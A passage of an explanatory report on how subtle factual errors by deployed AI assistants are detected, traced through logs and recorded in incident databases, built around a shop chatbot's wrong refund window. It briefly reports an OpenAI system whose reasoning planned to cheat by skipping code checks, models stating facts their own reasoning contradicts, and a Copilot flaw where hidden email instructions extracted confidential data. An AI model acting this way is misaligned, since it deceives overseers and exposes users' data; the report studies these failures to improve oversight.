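The figures for real complaints are also less certain than those for planted errors. The researchers used another automated check to decide whether an answer had fixed the problem, and compared a sample of its decisions with a person's. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they agreed at 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes, including in the 34% result, may therefore have been errors by the automated check.

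A shop can help the judge by giving it the current policy, so that it only needs to compare two numbers. With only general knowledge, the judge may approve "60 days" because many shops have such a policy, which may also be why the assistant guessed it. Complaints also help because they can contain information that neither model has. Even when feedback said only that the answer was wrong, much like a thumbs down, the share of planted errors fixed rose by about three percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and about ten for Qwen3-8B.

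### Replaying old conversations before release

The methods so far detect errors in a system that customers are already using. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, the method Williams and colleagues used to predict changes in prohibited content, which looks for problems before release. A new model writes the next reply in real conversations with an older one, and model judges check the replies for both known and new kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI runs the same judges on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

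The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Most of the forecasts were retrospective. Williams and colleagues completed the final ones for GPT-5.4 after its release, but before looking at the real results.

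The study provides little information about ordinary factual errors. The closest of its 20 categories, "fabricated facts", covers only statements that a model presents as true although its own written reasoning indicates that they aren't. The forecast for this category was also poor. Williams and colleagues predicted 127 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual figure was 322. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 268 would have been more accurate.

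A rate of 322 per 100,000 is about 0.3%. In OpenAI's earlier chart, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking responses contained a major incorrect claim, about 15 times that rate. The models and measurement methods differ, but the gap suggests that most factual errors are honest mistakes, which this category leaves out.

False alarms are a concern here too, because all of these rates are based on what the judges flagged. If a judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of good replies, about 100 of the 322 cases would be false alarms. Williams and colleagues tested their judges but acknowledge that the judges may be imperfect.

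In principle, the same method could forecast honest mistakes, since OpenAI says it can be used for any property of a model's replies. But it would need a judge that could tell true statements from false ones, and old conversations would need new reference answers where the facts had changed. OpenAI's data also left out business accounts and traffic from other companies' software, so it would not have included a shop's support assistant. The shop could still run a small simulation of its own before switching to a new model, by replaying last month's customer questions and comparing the new model's replies with the shop's current policies.

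### What practitioners say is missing

NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, describes more broadly why such monitoring is hard in practice. The researchers drafted categories from 23 papers and discussed them with more than 200 people from government, companies, universities and civil society at three workshops in April and May 2025. The researchers then extended the review to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks into six kinds of monitoring. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

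| Kind of monitoring | What it covers | Example for the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does it give the right refund window? |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Does it reply within a few seconds? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do customers notice wrong answers? |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Can someone trick it into approving a refund? |
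| Compliance | Laws, standards and policies | Do its answers respect consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Do shoppers in general lose money through errors like this? |

Subtle factual errors fall mainly under functionality monitoring, but how long they last depends partly on human factors. Participants raised human factors proportionally more often than the papers did, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Their report collects opinions and tests no methods, so it can't show which obstacle matters most.

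Several of the obstacles affect the methods above. Participants didn't know how large a change in performance should trigger a review, and according to some papers, human reviewers can't keep up as a system grows. Good monitoring was also expensive, and participants worried about how to review logs without invading users' privacy. One participant expected that people would ignore automatic pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy customers would answer them, which would exclude a customer who still believes she has 60 days.

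The most basic obstacle is the lack of ground truth. Correct answers for live data are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to a paper by Dolin and colleagues that Rao and colleagues cite. This is less of a problem for a shop, whose policies may fill only a few pages that someone on the staff knows well. The provider of a general assistant has no comparable set of pages covering all the questions people ask.

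## Tracing an error's cause from logs after the fact

Someone who receives a report of a wrong answer and can act on it still has to work out why the system gave that answer. Providers' incident records are some of the best evidence of how such investigations go, although most of these records concern faults in a whole service rather than single false statements.

### What Microsoft's incident records show

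Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for other businesses, and its engineers record each incident in these services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of these records from June 2020 to February 2024 and compared them with records from Microsoft's other cloud services.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
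|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected, rather than monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among the incidents that monitors detected | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to bring an incident under control | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |

The people who detected incidents included both Microsoft's engineers and customers. Incidents in the AI services took about 70% longer to bring under control. Company policy kept the actual times secret, so the reported units are useful only for comparison. Chen and colleagues attribute the delay partly to immature monitoring, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Incidents detected by people were also reassigned between teams more often (14.3%) than those detected by monitors (9.3%).

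The researchers examined symptoms, causes and repairs in a smaller set of high-severity incidents. Invalid output was the main symptom in 14.5% of them. Most of these cases involved low-quality or meaningless content, and in the rest, filters let harmful text through or blocked harmless text. In the other 85.5% of incidents, the service was slow or failing, or engineers or customers couldn't get a model or other resource running.

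Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the high-severity incidents, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the repairs. Engineers under time pressure preferred quicker fixes, such as undoing a recent update, which can restore a service without removing the bug. In 19.7% of incidents, the problem cleared up by itself.

The same strange answer could also come from a faulty chip, a wrong setting, a defect in the code or a customer's misuse of the service.

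These figures come from service incidents, and nobody would have opened a high-severity record for one wrong refund window. They also don't measure how often engineers look for a cause and fail to find it, because Chen and colleagues studied causes only in incidents that already had a detailed explanation.

### How Anthropic traced three overlapping faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes one investigation from the first complaints to the repairs. Anthropic runs its Claude models on several kinds of chip, on its own service and through Amazon and Google. In August 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse.

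| Fault | Began | Effect | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong kind of server | 5 August | Worse answers from the model Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in computer code | 2 September |
| A code change triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip | 25 or 26 August (the account gives both) | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of the model's options | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

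Some users complained in early August that answers had got worse, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The routing error affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at the time. By late August, complaints were frequent and persistent enough that Anthropic opened an investigation. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints jumped that day, but the company did not immediately connect them with the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic made its first repair to the routing 30 days after the error began.

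Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests gave noisy results and missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked like random deterioration. The routing error alone produced contradictory reports, because a user who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with follow-up questions, while other users noticed nothing. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback, which kept them from the examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

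The history of the compiler bug went back further, to December 2024, when engineers found that the most probable word sometimes disappeared from the model's options, and they added a workaround. In August they corrected what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. This bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a server handles together), and switching debugging tools on or off could make it appear or disappear. Engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but they undid the August change there too as a precaution.

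*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public status page for the incident, reported on 12 September that the company had identified the root causes. The page marked the incident resolved on 17 September. Anthropic replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation and developed tests that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service and build tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing users' privacy.

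These faults resembled a subtle factual error in that they were intermittent, the company's tests missed them and the early complaints looked like noise. The refund error would still be harder to find. Anthropic's faults affected many kinds of request, so many people could notice that answers had got worse, and Thai characters in an English answer are obvious. Engineers could also compare a broken server with a working one without knowing the right answer to any question. That comparison wouldn't reveal the refund error, because every server is working properly when the shop's assistant copies an old policy page.

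Similar problems returned in March and April 2026, when users complained about Anthropic's programming assistant. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes. One reduced how long the model reasoned by default, another contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and the last told the model to keep its answers short. Neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the deletion bug. The company says it was able to make the repairs because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

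### Six possible causes of the wrong refund window

The shop's engineer has to explain why the assistant told a customer on 5 March that she had 60 days. At least six causes are plausible:

- The search found an outdated policy page with the figure 60, and the assistant copied it.
- The search found no page with the refund window, and the assistant guessed.
- The search found the current page, but the assistant ignored or misread it.
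- The assistant would usually have answered "30 days", but it chooses its words partly at random and happened to produce "60".
- The provider had updated the model, or someone had changed the *prompt*, the standing instructions that go to the model with every question.
- The model had learned a false figure in training.

The most useful record is the text of the passages the search returned. If they give the refund window as 60 days, the assistant probably copied it from an outdated page. If they give no refund window, the search failed. If they give only 30 days, the engineer can rule out both of these causes, leaving the others on the list. The record is less decisive if the search returned both the old page and the new one, and the engineer would then need to rerun the request without the old page.

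Suppose the passages gave only 30 days. Four possible causes remain, and the table shows how to separate each pair.

| Possible causes | Record needed | What the engineer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Page ignored, or chance | The probability the model gave to "60" | High if the model consistently misreads the page, low if the answer was a fluke |
| Page ignored, or an update | Dated versions of the model and prompt | Whether the errors began when a version changed |
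| Page ignored, or a false belief | The complete request, including the passages | Whether the model still answers "60" without the policy page |
| Chance, or an update | Dated versions of the model and prompt | Whether wrong answers became more common after a change |
| Chance, or a false belief | The probability the model gave to "60" | Low for a fluke, high for a belief |
| An update, or a false belief | Dated versions of the model and prompt | Whether the previous version also answers "60" |

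The causes can also combine. For instance, after a failed search, a model might give a false figure it learned in training. The engineer can see from the passages that the search failed, but needs the other records to explain why the model guessed 60 rather than 14.

Models seem to ignore a document fairly rarely if they see it before answering. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models short statements that contradicted what they had learned in training, such as the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the statement 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. A shop's policy pages are longer and messier than a single sentence, so these rates may not carry over. But the drop suggests that the engineer needs the whole conversation, because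 an assistant that searched only after guessing "60 days" might stick to its guess.

Software can do some of this sorting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule for tracing wrong answers, such as one given to an insurance officer about whether a policy covers damage from a burst water heater. If the retrieved passages lacked the information needed for the answer, the rule attributes the error to the search or the documents. If the passages had the information but did not support the answer, the rule attributes the error to the model. If they had the information and supported the answer, the reference answer or the judge is probably wrong, and a person should check. The rule identified the right cause for 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers, each with a planted cause.

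A similar rule did much worse on real errors. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a question-answering system and labelled 377 of its wrong answers by the stage where the error began. Their rule matched the human labels in only 57.8% of cases, even though it could use the correct answers and source passages. People attributed 161 of the errors to the search, but the rule attributed 40 of those to the model. Real errors are often harder to assign because a mistake at one stage causes others later.

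Some of these errors began before the search, when software split the documents into passages. For example, the system couldn't fully explain why the Philippines has so many typhoons because the search missed the relevant passage, which said only "the country". A shop could have the same problem if its software separated the sentence "You have 30 days" from the heading "Refunds". Leung and colleagues' categories leave out faults in the documents themselves, such as an outdated policy page.

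### When only the question and answer survive

If the shop kept only the customer's question and the assistant's answer, the engineer can't rule out any of the six causes from that record. They might find the old policy page in the shop's files, but that wouldn't prove that the search returned it on 5 March.

Asking the question again on 1 May reveals little about the cause either. If the assistant answers "60 days" ten times out of ten, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the other explanations remain possible. If it answers "30 days" every time, the original error may have been due to chance, or someone may have changed the page, the prompt or the model since March. Even if nothing has changed, an assistant that gives the wrong figure one time in ten will give ten correct answers in a row 35% of the time. The engineer would have to ask 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error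 at least once.

Research on more complicated systems, in which several AI components pass work to one another, gives some idea of how much the missing records matter. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that developers could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of 184 failures from an earlier collection using the components' outputs alone. The researchers then collected 220 failures with full records and had a model look for the step that made each failure inevitable. The model found the right step 30% of the time with the full records, and 17% without the inputs and details of the system's setup.

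Fuller records nearly doubled the success rate, but the model was still wrong in 70% of cases. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) reports somewhat better results on a narrower task. The researchers planted false facts in the documents an assistant found during a series of searches, then let it continue. When the false fact entered at the second search, a model that read the record identified the right search in 49% of 51 failures. A method that repaired one search at a time and checked whether the answer improved reached 59%, which was not significantly better. Both methods were given the correct final answer, which an engineer might not have. The shop's assistant may search only once per question, which would make its errors easier to trace.

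### Why a replay may not reproduce the error

Engineers use the word *replay* both for reconstructing a past run from its log and for sending the request to the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that does the first, using the model's recorded responses instead of new ones. This reliably shows what the rest of the software did, but not whether the model would repeat its answer or how it would have answered with a different policy page. To find that out, the engineer has to call the model again.

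The new answer may differ even if the request is identical. Many models have a setting called *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. At temperature 0, the model should choose the most probable word every time and so give the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why this often fails. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of a sum can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

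A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can slightly change how the results are rounded. If "30" and "60" are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one the model outputs. The answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment, and the shop has no way to record that number.

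Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured how much answers vary in practice by asking seven commercial models, each through two services, whether documents about blood glucose meters met particular requirements. Each of the 14 combinations of model and service received the same 70 requests five times a day for two days, at the least random settings it accepted. All 14 gave varying answers to at least one request, and in 12 the verdict itself changed, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". The least stable combination, gpt-6-luna through Microsoft's service, changed its verdict on 18 of the 70 requests within a single day.

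Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts throughout each day, but one or two of them, depending on the service, changed from the first day to the second under the same model name. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on four requests through Anthropic's own service and on none through Amazon's, though that difference could be due to chance. Its wording also varied far more through Anthropic's service, which was very unlikely to be due to chance. A log such as the shop's should therefore include the date and the service as well as the model's name.

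A company that runs its own model can replay its answers exactly. Suzuki ran an open model on a single machine, using software that prevents batch size from affecting the result, and all 700 answers were identical. The software made the work take 18% longer in a test with eight simultaneous senders. The answers still depended on the type of chip and the software's settings, so the company would also have to record both.

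A record can also look complete when something is missing. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved snapshots of a simulated system whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot matched one another in all 24 cases tested, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. An engineer who compared the copies only with each other would therefore have missed the fault. The snapshots lacked the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that as well, every copy matched the original.

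One replay therefore proves little, whether or not it reproduces the error. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) recommends recording everything that can vary and reporting how often a replay matches the original. The shop's engineer could send the saved request 100 times with the old policy page and 100 times without it. If the assistant answers "60 days" 90 times with the page and twice without it, the page is very probably a cause.

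Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that explanations of AI failures generally need this kind of evidence. A record may contain both an old page and a wrong answer, but only a rerun that changes just the page can show that one led to the other. The provider must also still offer the same version of the model. A silent update could make the comparison misleading, because it would measure how the new model responds to the old page.

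The shop might detect such an update statistically. The probabilities that a model assigns to words vary a little from one request to the next, so *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tests whether two sets of them come from the same distribution. This works only if the service supplies the probabilities and the shop collected some before the update.

### When several causes act together

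Even a well-designed rerun may reveal only part of the cause. Suppose the shop left the old policy page in its files, the search ranked that page above the current one, and the prompt included no instruction to prefer the newest page. The error required all three, so correcting any one would have prevented it.

These repairs differ in how well they prevent similar errors. Deleting the old page will correct the refund answers, but the next time the shop changes its delivery charges, the assistant may copy an old page about those. The lack of any routine for removing old pages is therefore a better candidate for the root cause.

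Anthropic's compiler bug shows the same pattern, since it did no harm until engineers removed the workaround. The April 2026 instruction to keep answers short may be another example. Anthropic found that it hurt Claude's programming in combination with other prompt changes, but doesn't say whether it would have been harmless alone. Weeks of testing before release found no problem. Engineers later ran a wider range of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance.

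Removing one factor at a time can also mislead when either of two factors could cause the error alone. If the model has wrongly learned that the window is 60 days and the search also returns the old page, deleting the page leaves the answer unchanged, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the page was harmless. The engineer can avoid this by testing combinations of factors. Three suspected factors have eight combinations, so 20 runs of each would take only 160 requests. But the shop can't remove what a provider's model has learned, so it may have to infer that factor from how the model answers without any documents.

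### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

When asked why it said 60 days, the assistant generates a new answer in the same way as its others. It might apologise and blame outdated information because that is a common explanation for such mistakes, even if the real cause was chance.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is more useful because it dates from the time of the error. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe a test in which the written reasoning of one of OpenAI's systems revealed a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. They also warn that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but the engineer can still use it to decide what to test. If it mentions a policy page with a 60-day limit, the engineer should remove that page and run the request again.

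### What the provider and the deployer each know

The shop and the provider each have only part of the evidence. The shop has its policy pages, its prompt, its search results and probably the conversation. The provider knows which version of the model answered, which hardware it ran on and how the model calculated its probabilities. If the retrieved passages gave 30 days and the assistant answered 60, the shop can see that the answer didn't match the passages but may not be able to tell whether an update was responsible. The provider can check for an update but may not know that 60 is wrong.

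Which service the shop buys the model through may also matter. At its peak in August 2025, Anthropic's routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on the company's own service, but only 0.18% through Amazon and less than 0.0004% through Google.

Responsibility for the repair is also divided. The shop has to replace an outdated page, and the provider has to deal with a faulty update. If the model ignores a correct page, the shop can reword its prompt and the provider can train the model to follow documents more closely, so each may expect the other to act. Practitioners at the NIST workshops described poor information sharing, which would make such disputes harder to settle.

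### What Ezell and colleagues would have companies record

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for investigating such cases, based on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. They wrote it for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own with tools such as web browsers, but say parts of it apply to AI systems in general. The framework divides causes into three groups, which the table applies to the refund error.

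| Group | What it covers | Possible example at the shop | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, training methods, the prompt, and the software around the model | The prompt doesn't tell the assistant to prefer the newest page | System documentation, prompts, logs of the surrounding software, and a history of changes |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information available | The shop's files still contain the old policy page | Users' questions, retrieved text, and the versions and errors of tools |
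| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The assistant overlooks the date on the old page | Written reasoning, answers and actions |

"Cognitive errors" are flaws in what the system does, and the researchers don't assume that it thinks like a person. They expect system and contextual factors to lead to a cognitive error, which then leads to harm. For example, the shop's assistant may overlook the date because the prompt never mentioned dates and someone left an old page in the files. After finding that the assistant overlooked the date, the engineer should therefore keep looking for what made that mistake likely.

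Ezell and colleagues recommend that a company's incident report include the exact version of the model and system, settings such as the temperature, basic information about the tools, and the relevant parts of the log with sensitive details removed. They say the company should also keep full records of every component's inputs and outputs, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers, and a history of changes to the model and the surrounding software. Investigators could request these records if the incident deserved a closer look. In severe cases, they might also need secure access to the same version of the model to reconstruct what happened.

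The researchers applied the framework to one real case, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public information suggested factors in all three groups, but it couldn't show whether the assistant had failed to distinguish the attackers' instructions from a user's request, or had distinguished them and followed the attackers' instructions anyway. Developers would probably fix those two failures differently. The case illustrates the need for better records, but it doesn't test whether investigators who had them would find the right cause. The low success rates in the experiments by Pothuru and others are a reason not to assume they would.

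### The privacy cost of fuller logs

The main objection to keeping this information is that people tell assistants private things. A conversation about a refund may contain a name, an address and an order number, and people tell general assistants about their health, money and relationships. An employee could misuse any stored conversation, or a thief could steal it. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that storage costs money and that companies are unsure how detailed incident records would affect their legal liability.

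According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Under a 30-day limit, the provider would have deleted the record of the refund conversation on 4 April, ten days before the customer discovered the error. The best evidence would then have been gone unless the shop had kept its own log.

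Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a limited time, and longer if an incident needs investigation. This is reasonable for errors that people notice quickly, but subtle errors are often noticed only after the logs have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues also suggest longer storage for riskier uses, such as help with financial decisions, but this probably wouldn't cover a question about refunds at a clothes shop.

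The shop could instead delete the customer's words after a month and keep the rest of the log for a year, since the policy passages, the model and prompt versions, and the probability of "60" reveal little or nothing about her. It could save more space by logging only a version number for each policy page and keeping one copy of every version. Some causes would be harder to test without her exact question, particularly if its wording triggered the error. Removing only names and addresses would preserve more evidence, but the remaining details can sometimes identify people.

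A service can also keep full logs for a small random sample of conversations. If it gives the same wrong answer ten times a day, as in the earlier calculation, a 1% sample would include one example about every ten days. The sample probably wouldn't include the conversation a customer complained about, but an engineer who knew what error to look for could use any other example with the same cause. An error that had happened only once or twice would almost certainly be missing from the sample.

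## What public incident databases record and miss

Companies keep most of their logs and complaints private, so outsiders studying how AI systems fail often turn to public incident databases. Four of the best known are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. All four depend on failures first becoming public, usually through the press.

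| Database | Where entries come from | What qualifies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions from the public and the editors, mostly news stories | An alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Human editors |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Actual harm (an incident) or plausible future harm (a hazard) | Language models |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public sources and submissions | A public event that causes harm or could cause it | Human editors |
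| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | The same test as its source | A language model sorts existing entries |

### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, and an editor accepts or rejects it. The inclusion test uses the word "alleged" because editors record public allegations and don't rule on every factual claim, according to the database's guide for editors. They also keep a separate category, "issues", for alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that a backlog of issues had built up in the review queue because a risk has to lead to an actual event before it counts as an incident.

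Editors group reports about the same event under one incident number, write a summary and name the organisations that developed or deployed the system. Outside groups have added classifications by cause and type of harm, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that none covers the whole database. A full copy from 27 July 2026 contained 1,597 incidents.

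Very few people edit the AI Incident Database. Its *About* page names two incident editors and credits one, Daniel Atherton, with contributing 902 new incidents, more than half of the total. The number of entries in a given month therefore depends partly on how much time Atherton has.

An entry can also appear long after the event. In September 2026 the front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed a five-week-old news story about an AI system that transcribed an Australian patient's appointment and added a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. Another report listed that week, about a Kansas police lieutenant who used a licence-plate reader to track his wife, came from a story published in October 2022.

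The OECD's monitor is much faster because software does nearly all the work. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024. A news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. One OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles and checks whether the event is already in the monitor.

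The OECD's software collects articles for only four days after an event, and it is likely to treat later coverage as a separate event. The OECD doesn't verify the articles, and it puts the output at about 10 new incidents and hazards a day in one place and about 30 in another.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds analysis to the incidents in the AI Incident Database, such as a rating of harm severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), but it adds no new incidents. A failure that appears in both therefore counts as one record.

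### Why subtle errors rarely get in

The refund error would appear in one of these databases only if a customer discovered that the answer was wrong, lost something because of it, and interested a reporter in the story. The customer with the coat met the first two conditions, but a newspaper is unlikely to write about one refused refund. Customers who never learned that they had been misled could not have told a reporter about it.

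In the earlier calculation, one error in 500 led to a report. If one report in 1,000 led to a news story, the press would cover one error in 500,000, and a system that made the error ten times a day would run for about 137 years before the first story. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and a single dramatic case could attract reporters at once. The Australian patient's case was dramatic because the system had falsely recorded illegal drug use, and she knew the record was false. If it had recorded the wrong year for an old operation, she might not have noticed, and the error probably wouldn't have made the news.

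An audit of scientific papers gives an idea of how much the databases leave out. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in references to nonexistent works after language models came into wide use. Its conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932 invented references, about 90 times the number of incidents of all kinds in the AI Incident Database. Moderators of preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. References are unusually easy to audit because a program can look them up. Most of the invented ones would not count as incidents unless somebody could point to a harm.

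Companies could fill some of the gap by publicly reporting their own failures. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that both developers and users report too little.

### Whether companies tell their investors

Companies listed on a US stock exchange have to tell investors about events that matter to the business, so these disclosures could be another way for AI failures to become public. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested this in *The AI incident disclosure shadow* by matching incidents from the AI Incident Database to the companies' securities filings.

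The study began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026. It had to exclude most of them, including 398 that named no specific organisation and 243 that involved private companies, a group that would have included OpenAI. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, with Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta accounting for more than half. For each incident, the study searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

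| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 (1.3%) |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 (1.0%) |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 (90.6%) |
| Nothing related | 22 (7.2%) |

The general language covered both the kind of technology and the kind of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. For example, a company might warn about chatbots but not about false information.

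Most of the incidents that appeared had cost a lot of money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported $478 million in connection with its self-driving cars. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors appeared, even indirectly.

Chincholikar and Chawla got the same result when they extended the search to 24 months, and they found no missed disclosures when they read all the filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents. But they didn't search press releases, company blogs or investor calls, where companies might have discussed incidents. They also stress that not disclosing an incident isn't evidence of wrongdoing, since companies have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. A wrong refund window would almost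 never meet that standard, so filings are unlikely to reveal subtle errors.

### Two companies whose chatbots misstated a policy

Two well-known cases resemble the refund error but came to light at very different speeds.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to the airline's policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew, applied for the discount and was refused. In early February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat, and an employee admitted that the answer was misleading. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages.

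In April 2025, a user of Cursor, a programming tool, wrote to its support address to ask why switching computers kept logging them out. An AI assistant that signed itself "Sam" replied that each subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such policy. The user posted the reply on Reddit, where other customers objected and some said they were cancelling. About three hours later, a Cursor employee wrote that the answer was wrong and had come from an AI support assistant.

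The detection delay was about three months for Air Canada and several hours for Cursor. Each figure starts from the one conversation we know about, so it is too short if the chatbot had given other customers the same answer earlier.

A company is likely to hear about a false answer sooner if it takes something away from customers than if it promises them something. Cursor's invented policy fitted what the user had seen, and many of the people who complained seem to have believed it. They were angry about the policy, and an employee who read their complaints knew that it didn't exist. Air Canada's chatbot gave a welcome answer, so Moffatt had no reason to object until the airline refused the claim. The 60-day refund window is the same kind of error.

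The press covered Cursor's mistake within days but covered the Air Canada case mainly after the ruling, which came 15 months after the chat. If Moffatt had accepted the airline's refusal, as many people would over a few hundred dollars, incident databases would have had nothing to record.

### False citations in court

In court, by contrast, other people check what a lawyer files, and some want to find mistakes. In 2023 two New York lawyers representing a client who was suing the airline Avianca filed a document that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the judge that they couldn't find several of them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

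Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, has collected such cases since April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It had 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025, in a blog post also titled *AI Hallucination Cases*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Although it covers only one kind of mistake in one profession, it has more entries than the whole AI Incident Database had in July.

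The checks still miss errors. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes a Georgia judge who ruled for a party that had apparently cited fake cases. Appeal judges later threw out the order.

Errors in court filings can also be subtle. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a citation may refer to a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's argument. Searching for the case's name won't reveal the problem, so someone has to read the decision. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court's statement in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. Courts presumably catch fewer of these errors than of invented cases, so the database is likely to under-represent them, just as complaints do.

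### Entries that blame AI without proof

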